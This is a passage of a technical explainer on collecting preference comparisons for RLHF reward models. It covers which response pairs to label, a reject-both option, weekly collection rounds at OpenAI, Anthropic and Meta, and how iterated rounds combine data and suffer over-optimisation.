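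They also prove that if the preference model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the labels on these pairs are correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N becomes very large. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 80%. But the guarantee requires the error to be small for every possible pair, and overrated responses tend to be the ones that score highest out of 64. The pairs also contain no new human judgment, so if the preference model overrates flattery, the new reward model will learn from pairs in which flattery wins.

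*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of schemes. Thirty open-weight models wrote responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. A group of small neural networks estimated each response's score, and the spread of their estimates measured the uncertainty in that score. Each scheme then picked two responses per prompt, and a large language model labelled the pair. For schemes that relied on the estimates, the team updated the networks after each batch.

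They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each finished dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also used each dataset to train a policy with DPO. The last column shows the policy's average score on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

| Pair chosen for each prompt | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.0% | 50.6% |
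| Two random responses | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Best of four and a random other | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Highest- and lowest-rated of all 30 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Most uncertain pair | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Two likely winners | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-32B always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% | 64.3% |

DeltaUCB, one of the researchers' own methods, estimates a range for each response's score and picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. It produced the best reward model and needed a label for only one pair per prompt, whereas finding the highest- and lowest-rated responses required the judge to rate all 30. The researchers treat differences of less than 2 percentage points between reward models as possible noise.

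Always labelling the larger Qwen model's response as preferred produced the best policy and the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Mixing two sources may also explain the poor reward model, since it can predict every label in that dataset just by recognising the larger model's style.

Of these schemes, pairing likely winners samples closest to the high-score tail, and it produced a worse reward model than random pairing did. This is evidence against using only such pairs, at least when an AI judge labels them by rating responses on a five-point scale, which may be too coarse to separate two strong answers. It is weaker evidence about heavy optimisation, because *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 poorly predicted which reward model produced the better policy.

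Choosing pairs well reduced the number of labels needed much more for policies than for reward models. With wide-gap pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 labels to match the benchmark score from the full dataset without active selection. The team still generated responses from all 30 models for every prompt, so the method reduced only the labeling.

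### How much a label adds

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a formula that seems to favour close pairs instead. If p is the probability that annotators prefer the first response, the information from one label is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the responses)²

The difference here is in whatever affects the reward model's scores, not in overall quality. The factor p × (1 − p) falls from 0.25 for two equally good responses to 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are similar in quality but different in other ways. For example, comparing a short answer with a long one of equal quality can teach the reward model not to favour length.

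This is compatible with the success of wide gaps. Suppose the responses differ in only one feature and the margin is proportional to that difference. The information from a label is then proportional to margin² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the better response. This is highest at a margin of about 2.4, where p is 92%. A margin of 0.2 gives only about 2% of that maximum, and a margin of 8 about 5%. Labels on very close or very wide pairs can therefore add little information.

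The paper's method for generating pairs is also called PILAF. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy, as usual. The other half, one response comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other comes from a version that moves part of the way back to the reference policy. Pairs take about 1.5 times as much computation to generate, on average, as ordinary ones.

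The PILAF team trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on new response pairs, which a Skywork reward model labeled in place of human annotators. In the second iteration of training, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward in about 40% less training time. The team counts this as a similar reduction in labels.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.2 |
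| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 |
| One sample each from the policy and the reference | −10.51 | 22.9 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 |

PILAF had the highest reward and a much lower KL divergence than ordinary sampling. When the team collected new pairs at every training step, PILAF's reward was only slightly higher than that of ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), but its KL divergence was still lower (15.4 against 21.5). These figures are indirect evidence about reward models because the method trains a policy directly. The labels also came from a simulated annotator.

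### Pairs the model is unsure about

Choosing pairs by uncertainty is a form of active learning, in which a model's current state determines which examples people label next. *CoAct* (2026) describes a common two-step version. The developer first keeps the prompts for which the policy's output is least predictable, then picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50.

However, a prediction near 50% can mean either that the reward model lacks data about the responses, in which case a label will help, or that it correctly judges them to be equally good, in which case the label is close to a coin toss. The small networks in ActiveUltraFeedback help separate these cases, because they should disagree when data is lacking and agree on similar scores for both responses when the two are equally good. Even so, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a reward model only 1.9 percentage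 points better than choosing random pairs did, which is within the team's margin for noise, and it also produced a worse policy.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares a similar two-step method with random selection at equal budgets, in DPO training that collects new responses as the policy changes. Its title suggests that random selection is a strong baseline, possibly because a modern policy's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be useful. A team without evidence from its own task could reasonably start with random pairs and add some with a wide gap.

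### When neither response is good enough

None of these schemes can show whether a response is acceptable, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of −2.0 and −3.0 give the same predicted preference as 2.0 and 1.0, even if both responses in the lower-scoring pair are unusable. Best-of-N sampling with a reward model trained only on comparisons always returns a response, so on a hard prompt it may return the best of N unacceptable ones.

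Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a third choice, which lets the annotator reject both responses. They fix the score of this option at zero, so that the probability of choosing response A is

P(A) = e^(r_A) / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The 1 in the denominator represents rejecting both. This anchors the scores, since adding a constant to both responses now changes the prediction.

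| Scores | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −2.0 and −3.0 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

A positive score now means that annotators would accept the response more often than they would reject it. The standard can differ between prompts, because people may forgive a small slip in a poem but not in a medical answer. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, also let annotators mark both responses as invalid, but its creators removed those examples before training.

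Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters continued the opening of a review. A sentiment classifier simulated the annotators and counted a continuation as acceptable if it was positive. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and tested it on 1,000 new prompts. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected responses improved, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210. With more candidates, there are more chances for a bad one to get a positive score.

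With anchored scores, a system can set a threshold and return nothing when no candidate reaches it. The threshold has to rise with the number of candidates, N, because each extra candidate adds another chance of a mistake. In one test, the system drew 16 candidates, stopped if one passed, and otherwise drew 16 more. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the improvement comes from the stricter threshold rather than the new kind of label, and the experiment involved no human annotators.

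The extra option also loses some information, because an annotator who rejects both responses doesn't say which is better. A developer who needs to know both which response is better and whether either is acceptable should ask two questions. Developers shouldn't discard some of the rejections to balance the dataset, because this shifts the zero point and makes bad responses look acceptable. If annotators reject most pairs, Rho and Lee recommend improving the model that writes the responses. If annotators almost never reject a pair, ordinary comparisons may be enough.

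## Collecting new comparisons as the model improves

The responses that developers compare come from the models they have at the time. Training then changes what the policy writes, and the reward model has been trained on few comparisons of the new responses. Many developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds, using each new version of the policy to write responses for the next round.

### One round

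1. Developers deploy the latest policy, often alongside older versions, in an interface where annotators can write prompts or hold a conversation.
2. The deployed models write two responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.
3. Developers add the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds. "Combining rounds, and how the loop fails" discusses how much weight each round should get.
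4. They retrain the reward model on the combined data, usually starting again from a language model instead of updating the last reward model.
5. They train a new policy against the new reward model and deploy it for the next round.

In the hypothetical example from the first section, the 50,000 comparisons contained only about ten answers of an overrated kind, but the trained policy wrote such answers 69% of the time. If that policy writes both responses for one round of 5,000 new comparisons, about 6,900 of the 10,000 responses will be of this kind, and about 2,100 comparisons will pair one of these with a different kind of response.

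Suppose annotators actually think these answers are worse, with a true margin of −1.0. The standard error of the estimated margin would be about 0.7 with ten comparisons and about 0.05 with 2,100. The retrained reward model would score the answers much lower, and the next policy would almost never produce them. This correction depends on annotators noticing what is wrong with the answers.

### From continuous updates to batches

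*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this loop at OpenAI. The researchers used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked annotators to pick the best of four responses. They trained the reward model before reinforcement learning began, then retrained it 19 times while the policy was training. Each time, they started afresh and made one pass over all the labels collected so far.

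Training paused whenever the annotators fell behind this schedule:

labels needed = initial labels + (total labels − initial labels) × (1 − (1 − progress)²)

Here, progress is the fraction of policy training completed. Of the labels due after the start of training, annotators had to supply 75% by the halfway point.

To find out whether the updates helped, Ziegler and colleagues trained another policy with a reward model that had learned only from the original model's responses. Both policies used 60,000 labels. Annotators preferred the summaries from the policy with the updated reward model 64% of the time for Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% for news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, the two approaches did about equally well with 5,000 labels. The researchers suggest this may be because the style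 tasks needed so little data.

The summarisation results are less certain than they look, because training runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 labels 60% of the time. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance differences between runs could explain a large part of the advantage from updating.

Continuous updates also made it hard to check the annotators' work, because new labels went into training almost immediately and the team often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. Policies trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators still preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect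 that some annotators mainly checked for copying, which is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Continuous updates also made the software harder to build and debug, since an error in collection, reward-model training or policy training stopped all three.

They recommended collecting in batches instead, and OpenAI's next summarisation project did so. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) alternated between sending annotators a large batch of comparisons and retraining the reward model on everything collected so far. Their annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the earlier project, annotators choosing the best of four Reddit summaries had agreed with researchers 46% of the time, and researchers had agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Batches probably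 explain only part of the improvement, because the team also trained its annotators more closely and gave them regular feedback.

The team trained four generations of reward model. Adding up the published label counts gives the following totals.

| Generation | Total comparisons | With at least one response from an RL-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 41,914 | 0 |
| 3 | 47,145 | 2,599 |
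| 4 | 64,709 | 14,680 |

Even in the last generation, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a response from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The rest used responses from people, from models fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and from best-of-N sampling.

The policies that supplied responses had moved progressively further from their starting models, with KL divergences of 1.8, 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final policy of the same size had a KL divergence of 18 nats, so its reward model had been trained on some responses from a policy that had moved about as far, though the two may have moved in different directions.

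Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between generations, so it's impossible to tell from their results how much of the progress came from repeated collection.

Annotators' standards may also change over many rounds of collection, which can make a new policy appear better or worse than an old one for reasons unrelated to its responses. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators compare a summary from the supervised model with a human-written one in most batches. How often annotators preferred one to the other stayed roughly the same throughout the project.

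### Anthropic's three datasets

In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from three successive kinds of model, all with about 52 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Source of responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Initial language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N | Initial model, mostly best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained policies | 22,000 | None |

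The initial model learned to act as an assistant by imitating how it behaved when given example dialogues. A reward model trained on the base dataset selected the responses for the second dataset. For the third dataset, the team trained new policies about once a week for roughly five weeks and deployed them to the annotators.

Each conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the base dataset come from only about 11,000 conversations. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons came from the initial model, so the reward model had very little data on how the later policies handled harmful requests. It also lacked examples of good refusals.

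Anthropic's researchers believed that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the training data had too few comparisons between high-scoring responses. A policy trained to maximise the score should write such responses, so they collected new comparisons of its outputs. They called this approach "iterated online RLHF", although they trained a new model in each round and online learning usually means continuing to train the same one.

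To check whether the data had changed as they hoped, they scored held-out helpfulness responses from all three datasets with the final reward model. Scores shifted upward from the base dataset to the best-of-N dataset, and again to the online dataset. The two later datasets had many more responses in the upper tail. The reward model was also less accurate on each successive dataset.

The shift in the histograms is weaker evidence than it seems. The team had trained each policy to score highly with an earlier reward model, and the final reward model was trained on much of the same data. A policy that had only learned to exploit errors that both reward models shared would also have scored higher. Annotators' preferences between policies are better evidence because they don't depend on the reward model.

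RLHF also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which reduces the variety of the comparisons. The team tried to counter this by deploying several snapshots at once, taken from different points in reinforcement learning and from different rounds. Some had trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The team wrote that using several snapshots "perhaps" improved the variety of the data. It also let them compare policies using labels they needed anyway.

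### A controlled test of newer data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred policies trained on all three datasets to policies trained on the first two. However, besides fresh data, the newer policies had a dataset about 20% larger, better reinforcement-learning settings, and a reward model that could process twice as much of a conversation.

Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two helpfulness datasets of equal size. One contained the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other contained about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, using the same settings. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was trained on the mixture.

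This is good evidence that replacing some of the initial model's comparisons with newer ones improves the policy. But the mixture contained as much best-of-N data as online data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. A mixture of only base and best-of-N comparisons might have done nearly as well. That would matter to a small team, because best-of-N sampling doesn't require training a new policy every week. The tested mixture also included responses from more kinds of model, so some of the benefit may have come from variety.

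The policies also trained on different prompts, since each used those from its own comparison dataset along with others that a language model had generated. Annotators who chat with a better assistant may ask harder questions, so the second policy may have trained on more useful prompts.

Another possible explanation is that the annotators improved. Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data at the stage when the team selected its regular annotators. The researchers think annotator quality probably rose over time. If so, the later comparisons would have been more useful even if the same model had written every response. They also note that experienced annotators may have moved on to more unusual conversations because the team discouraged repetition, which could have had the opposite effect. Having the same people label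 responses from old and new policies during the same weeks would have avoided this uncertainty.

The two datasets were the same size, but the online one would have required more comparisons to collect from scratch, because the team needed policies it had already trained using tens of thousands of earlier comparisons. A new team limited to 44,000 comparisons in total would have to train its first reward models on much smaller datasets, and the resulting policies would probably write worse responses for the later rounds. The experiment therefore measures the value of newer comparisons to a project already under way, but doesn't show the best way to allocate a fixed budget from the beginning.

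### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger collection for Meta's chat models, with 1,418,091 comparisons for helpfulness and safety gathered in 14 weekly batches.

| Batch | Comparisons in batch | Total so far | Average response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

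More than half of the comparisons came from the last four batches. In Anthropic's project, by contrast, less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons came from RLHF-trained policies.

Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. The team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. As the chat model improved, its responses changed, and the team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it has not trained on the new kinds of responses. The team therefore collected comparisons from the latest model before each new stage of policy training.

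Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. When a new version was ready, the next batch of comparisons included responses from both it and the previous version. Like Anthropic's use of several snapshots, this made the responses more varied and tested the new version on fresh prompts at no extra labelling cost.

The team trained reward models of different sizes on increasing amounts of the weekly data. Accuracy generally rose with each addition and had not levelled off by the end. Larger reward models were also more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. Because each week changed both the amount of data and its source, these results don't show whether comparisons from newer models helped more than an equal number from older ones would have. Training on equal numbers of early and late comparisons, then testing on the latest model's responses,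 would have separated the two effects.

Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move to more complex ones in later batches, so the later comparisons may have been valuable because they covered new skills.

The final helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test comparisons and 72.0% of Anthropic's. Meta's pairs had become harder to judge as its chat model improved, so the gap doesn't mean that the reward model was better at judging responses from Anthropic's assistant. "Checking the quality of the comparisons" covers this growing difficulty and the annotators' ratings of how strong each preference was.

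To watch for over-optimisation, the team also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the researchers suggested that repeated updates might be helping. This is plausible, but they did not report the natural comparison, a policy trained for as long against an outdated reward model. The training method also changed. The first four versions learned only by imitating best-of-N winners, and the team later added PPO, so the improvement from one version to the next reflects more than new comparisons.

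### A strong policy and an exploratory one

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) formalize the loop in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They point out that standard methods are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if the comparisons cover the whole range of possible prompts and responses. No fixed dataset can cover that range, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

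In their formulation, a dataset D starts with whatever comparisons already exist, or with none. Each round then has three steps:

1. Use everything in D to update two policies, π₁ and π₂.
2. Draw m prompts. For each one, take a response from π₁ and another from π₂, and obtain a label.
3. Add the m new comparisons to D.

The batch size m is large because retraining a language model is expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls this batched version "iterative RLHF" to distinguish it from updating the policies after every comparison.

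The first policy, the main agent, is the strong policy that the developer wants to improve. The second, the enhancer, explores by using variants of the main agent. If both responses came from the main agent, they might be so similar that the reward model would learn little from the label, but with two exploratory policies, many comparisons might involve responses that the final policy would never produce.

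The PILAF formula from the previous section shows how much exploration can help. If the two responses differ ten times as much in some feature and annotators remain about evenly split, each label is about 100 times as informative about that feature.

A developer must also choose the reference model for the KL penalty in each round. Xiong and colleagues always use the original model, but they describe a related method that uses the policy from the previous round. The choice affects how strongly the policy is optimised. If the previous policy becomes the reference and the scores stay the same, each round applies the optimal policy's factor of e^(score/β) again. After k rounds, the total factor is

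e^(k × score/β)

Running k rounds this way is equivalent to running a single round with β divided by k. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.033, so the policy can move further from its starting point with each round even though β stays the same. By the reasoning of the tail theorem, errors in the highest scores then do more damage. Real reward models change between rounds, which makes the effect less regular.

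Xiong and colleagues applied the theory to language models through an iterative version of DPO. They report that their methods beat ordinary DPO and RSO, the method based on statistical rejection sampling. Their best policy, built from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Like the other DPO results, these are only indirect evidence about reward models.

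### Rounds without new human labels

Most academic and open-source teams can't afford new human comparisons for every round. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), Dong, Xiong and colleagues at Salesforce and the University of Illinois describe a version of the loop in which a model labels the comparisons. They also released their models, data and code.

They first trained a labelling model on a mixture of public preference datasets. The current policy then wrote new responses, the labelling model compared them, and the team trained the policy on those comparisons with a DPO-style method. They justify generating new responses by citing measurements from Anthropic's 2022 project. By their reading, responses were on average more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as probable under the trained policy as under the initial one. A dataset collected from the initial model would therefore contain almost nothing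 like the responses that such a policy writes.

The team built a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one people would prefer. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows their accuracy on the four categories of RewardBench.

| Labelling model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 99.4% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% |
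| Model that reads both responses | 98.3% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 94.7% |

Reading the responses together helped most with reasoning. Both models were wrong on about a third of the hard chat comparisons. More pairs may resemble these as the policy improves and its responses become harder to tell apart.

Dong and colleagues suggest that model-made labels work because a reward model usually generalises better than a policy. A labelling model might identify a good response even if the policy rarely generates one. They cite earlier work in which PairRM, a small preference model, supplied useful labels over repeated rounds. The resulting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

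However, the labels contain no new human judgment, as with the best-versus-worst pairs in *West-of-N*. In the example at the start of this section, the reward model itself would label all 2,100 of the new comparisons that could have exposed its mistake. A team with a small labelling budget could have people label a sample of each round and retrain the labelling model on those labels.

### How developers buy repeated comparisons now

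According to Lambert, a small contract with a company that supplies human preference data typically costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Developers use the first deliveries mainly to clarify the instructions and check the work, and they expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

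To use the latest policy for the next delivery, the team training it has about a week to check a batch, retrain the reward model, and train and deploy the policy. If a step takes longer, annotators continue comparing responses from an older policy. The team may not be able to postpone the annotation, because suppliers schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead. Lambert writes that teams without enough experience can end up paying for comparisons from models they don't trust, and that developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never goes into a final model.

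Some companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT has shown users two responses and asked which they prefer, and image generators such as Midjourney record which of several images a user selects. These comparisons automatically involve current models' responses to users' real prompts. Whether a company trains on them or uses them only to compare models depends on the product.

The public record doesn't show how widely the leading laboratories use weekly rounds today. Lambert wrote in 2026 that collecting preference data is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and that the need for on-policy comparisons "is not well documented". His examples of repeated training are still the early versions of Claude and Llama 2, which relied on weekly batches of labels from human annotators. A laboratory that now gets most of its labels from AI models could run much shorter rounds, but without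 regular human labels it would be less likely to discover that its reward model was wrong.

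## Combining rounds, and how the loop fails

After two rounds of collection, a team has two sets of comparisons, two reward models and two trained policies, and must decide what to carry into the third round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the main options in a simulation.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest round only; every round so far; an equal share from each round, keeping the total constant |
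| Which reward model to optimise | The newest; the average of all the models' scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Where to restart the policy | The original fine-tuned model; the latest policy; a point between the two |

Training on every round uses all the labels the team has paid for, but takes longer each time. Averaging the scores means running every reward model on every response, which by the fourth round takes four times as much compute as running one. Averaging the weights, the numbers inside the networks, gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than the newest one. Taking the lowest score is the most cautious option, because a response does well only if every reward model scores it highly.

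Restarting from the original model discards the earlier reinforcement learning, while restarting from the latest policy keeps that work along with any bad habits. The compromise sets each weight of the policy to

new starting point = (1 − η) × previous starting point + η × latest policy

With η = 1 the team starts each round from the latest policy, and with η = 0 from the original model. The KL penalty applies only to movement since the start of the round, so for any η above zero the policy can drift further from the original model each round.

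### A four-round simulation

Wolf and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new reward model and then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran every setting with eight random seeds except the simplest, which had four. That setting used the newest comparisons and the newest reward model, and restarted the policy from the original model.

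Over-optimisation was severe in the first round, with the gold score falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, all three ways of combining comparisons kept the gold score positive at the same KL divergences when the policy restarted from the original model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every setting.

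Average scores did not show all of the remaining problem. The team also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after scaling both to the same mean and spread. At high KL divergence, the distributions moved apart again in every round, most rapidly in the first.

### Which comparisons to keep

Training on every round's comparisons gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on equal shares from each round did slightly better than training on the newest round alone. Allowing the same instruction to appear more than once in the equal shares made little difference.

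By the fourth round, the winning method had 4,000 comparisons and the other two had 1,000 each, so its advantage may come mostly from having more data. Comparing equal shares with the newest round is a fairer test of whether old comparisons are useful in themselves, and it showed only a small benefit. Wolf and colleagues don't report a run with 4,000 comparisons from the original model, which would have shown how much the later policies' responses contributed.

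A small new round of comparisons can still change a reward model's scores when combined with a large stock of old ones, because the two mostly cover different responses and a flexible model can fit both. In the running example, the 50,000 old comparisons included only ten labels on the overrated kind of answer, against about 2,100 in the new round, so the new labels largely determine how the model scores that kind of answer.

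A less flexible reward model may have to compromise between rounds. Suppose that early responses were too short, so annotators preferred an extra 100 words by a margin of 1.0, and that the latest policy's responses are too long, so annotators now prefer responses 100 words shorter by the same margin. A reward model that can only give length a single weight, trained on 50,000 of the old comparisons and 5,000 of the new ones, would still favour the extra 100 words by about 0.8. Trained on the new round alone, it would always favour shorter responses, and the next policy might write too little. A reward model that can represent an ideal length would learn from both rounds.

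No reward model can fit all the rounds if the instructions to annotators changed between them. If the old guidelines favoured blunt refusals and the new ones favour explanations, similar pairs now have opposite labels. With the same numbers, the reward model would still score blunt refusals 0.8 higher than explanations. The team would have to relabel the affected comparisons or drop them.

### Merging reward models

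With the 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model, possibly because an old reward model is unreliable on new responses. If the first-round model scores the overrated answers 1.0 above the alternative and the retrained model scores them 1.0 below, the average difference is zero, so averaging removes half the correction. Taking the lowest score keeps the correction in this case, but it would also keep any mistake that scored a good response too low.

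When Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests with 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better. By the fourth round, both performed nearly as well as training on all the comparisons. Either method might therefore suit a team that has kept its old reward models but can't keep the data, for example because users have asked for it to be deleted.

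### Restarting the policy

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When a policy over-optimised in one round, the next policy did not inherit the resulting behaviour, but the reward model still benefited from comparisons that exposed it. The drawback is that each policy has to get from the original model to its final behaviour in a single round of training.

Restarting from the latest policy gave the worst results. When this was tested with equal shares of old and new comparisons, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The same comparisons improved the policy every round when it restarted from the original model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy, meaning that after so much training the policy's responses varied too little for further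 optimisation to change them.

The intermediate starting point gave steady gains on average, and larger ones with the bigger reward model, but it could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most severely. Wolf and colleagues suggest it might overtake a full restart over many more rounds, but they did not run the experiment long enough to find out.

A full restart also affects which comparisons the team needs. The restarted policy at first writes responses like the original model's, so the reward model has to score old mistakes as well as new ones. If the reward model was trained only on the latest policy's responses, its data may not include mistakes that policy had stopped making.

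### How far the results apply to larger models

The smaller reward models were 100 times smaller than the gold model, and the larger ones about 44 times smaller. A simulation needs a gap like this because human judgment is also more complicated than any reward model. But the gold model applied the same standard in all four rounds, whereas annotators disagree with each other, get tired and change their minds. Labels that conflict between rounds could make old comparisons less useful than they were in this simulation.

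There was also very little data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and two of the three options never used more than 1,000 at a time. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 may therefore help far more than going from 1 million to 4 million. The training was also unusually aggressive, with β set to 0.0001. The final policy in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project moved 18 nats from its starting model, less than a tenth of the distance at which the first-round policy collapsed here.

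The advice about merging reward models seems least likely to carry over, since roughly doubling their size was enough to change it. The advice to keep old comparisons is better supported, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all trained on accumulated data. The results on restarts fall between the two, because a policy that has lost its variety should be hard to retrain at any size, but a large one under a stronger KL penalty may never lose it.

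### Responses grow alike

Loss of variety doesn't require a faulty reward model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study loops in which the policy from one round supplies responses for the next and also helps set the reference for its KL penalty. They work mainly with identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that maximises

average chance of beating a sampled response − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

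Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. The first response's average chance of winning is then 0.1 higher than the second's, whatever the mix of the two in the sample. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of writing the first response by e (about 2.7), so the policy writes it 73% of the time. If the reference stays fixed, the share stays at 73% in later rounds. If each new policy becomes the next reference, the share rises to 88% after two rounds and 98% after four, so the second response nearly disappears even though 40% of people prefer it.

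Sampling from a better policy can also widen the gap between good responses' average win rates. Suppose two good responses make up 2% of a varied pool. One beats the other 60% of the time, and both beat everything else equally often. Their average win rates against the whole pool differ by only 0.002. If the policy writes only these two, the difference is 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for preferences that follow a consistent ranking, under some conditions on how the responses compare with the rest. They also note that the effect depends on the training method, since some objectives have the same ideal solution however the responses are sampled, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

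A loop can also fail to settle. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that mostly writes A will generate comparisons in which C looks best. Once the policy shifts to C, B looks best, and after it shifts to B, A looks best again. A Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent these preferences because it has to put the three responses in a single order. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy can keep cycling this way when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. They also identify combinations of sampling mix and reference updates that guarantee stability, so continuing to use some outside responses and part of the original reference can help with stability as well as coverage.

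If the current policy's candidates for a prompt get nearly identical scores or differ only in wording, that is an early sign that the loop is failing. Drawing more candidates won't help much if they are all versions of the same answer. Older snapshots of the policy, other models or human edits can restore the missing alternatives.

### Forgotten distinctions and lasting errors

As a policy improves, some mistakes disappear from its responses. Once a policy has stopped insulting users, for example, two of its responses will almost never differ in whether they contain an insult. A reward model trained only on the newest round then has almost no evidence about how bad insults are. Its accuracy on new comparisons can rise while its accuracy on old ones falls, and the team can easily miss the fall if it also replaces its test set every round.

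In the simulation, dropping old rounds did modest harm, perhaps because each reward model started from a pretrained language model and there were only four rounds. A reward model that keeps training on a short window of recent data may forget much more, as the next experiments suggest.

Errors can persist through the policy, the comparisons or the annotators. A full restart removes the policy's learned tendencies, and relabelling can fix comparisons made under bad instructions, but neither corrects a mistake that the annotators share. Rising agreement between the reward model and the newest labels may mean either that the reward model has improved or that the policy has stopped producing responses that are hard for the reward model to judge.

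### When the policy shapes its own judge

In repeated RLHF, unlike in ordinary statistical work, the reward model affects the data it is later trained on. A team trains a policy against the reward model, then retrains the reward model on that policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that this cycle would leave unchanged. Existing theory guarantees steady convergence to such a model only if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, especially when β is low.

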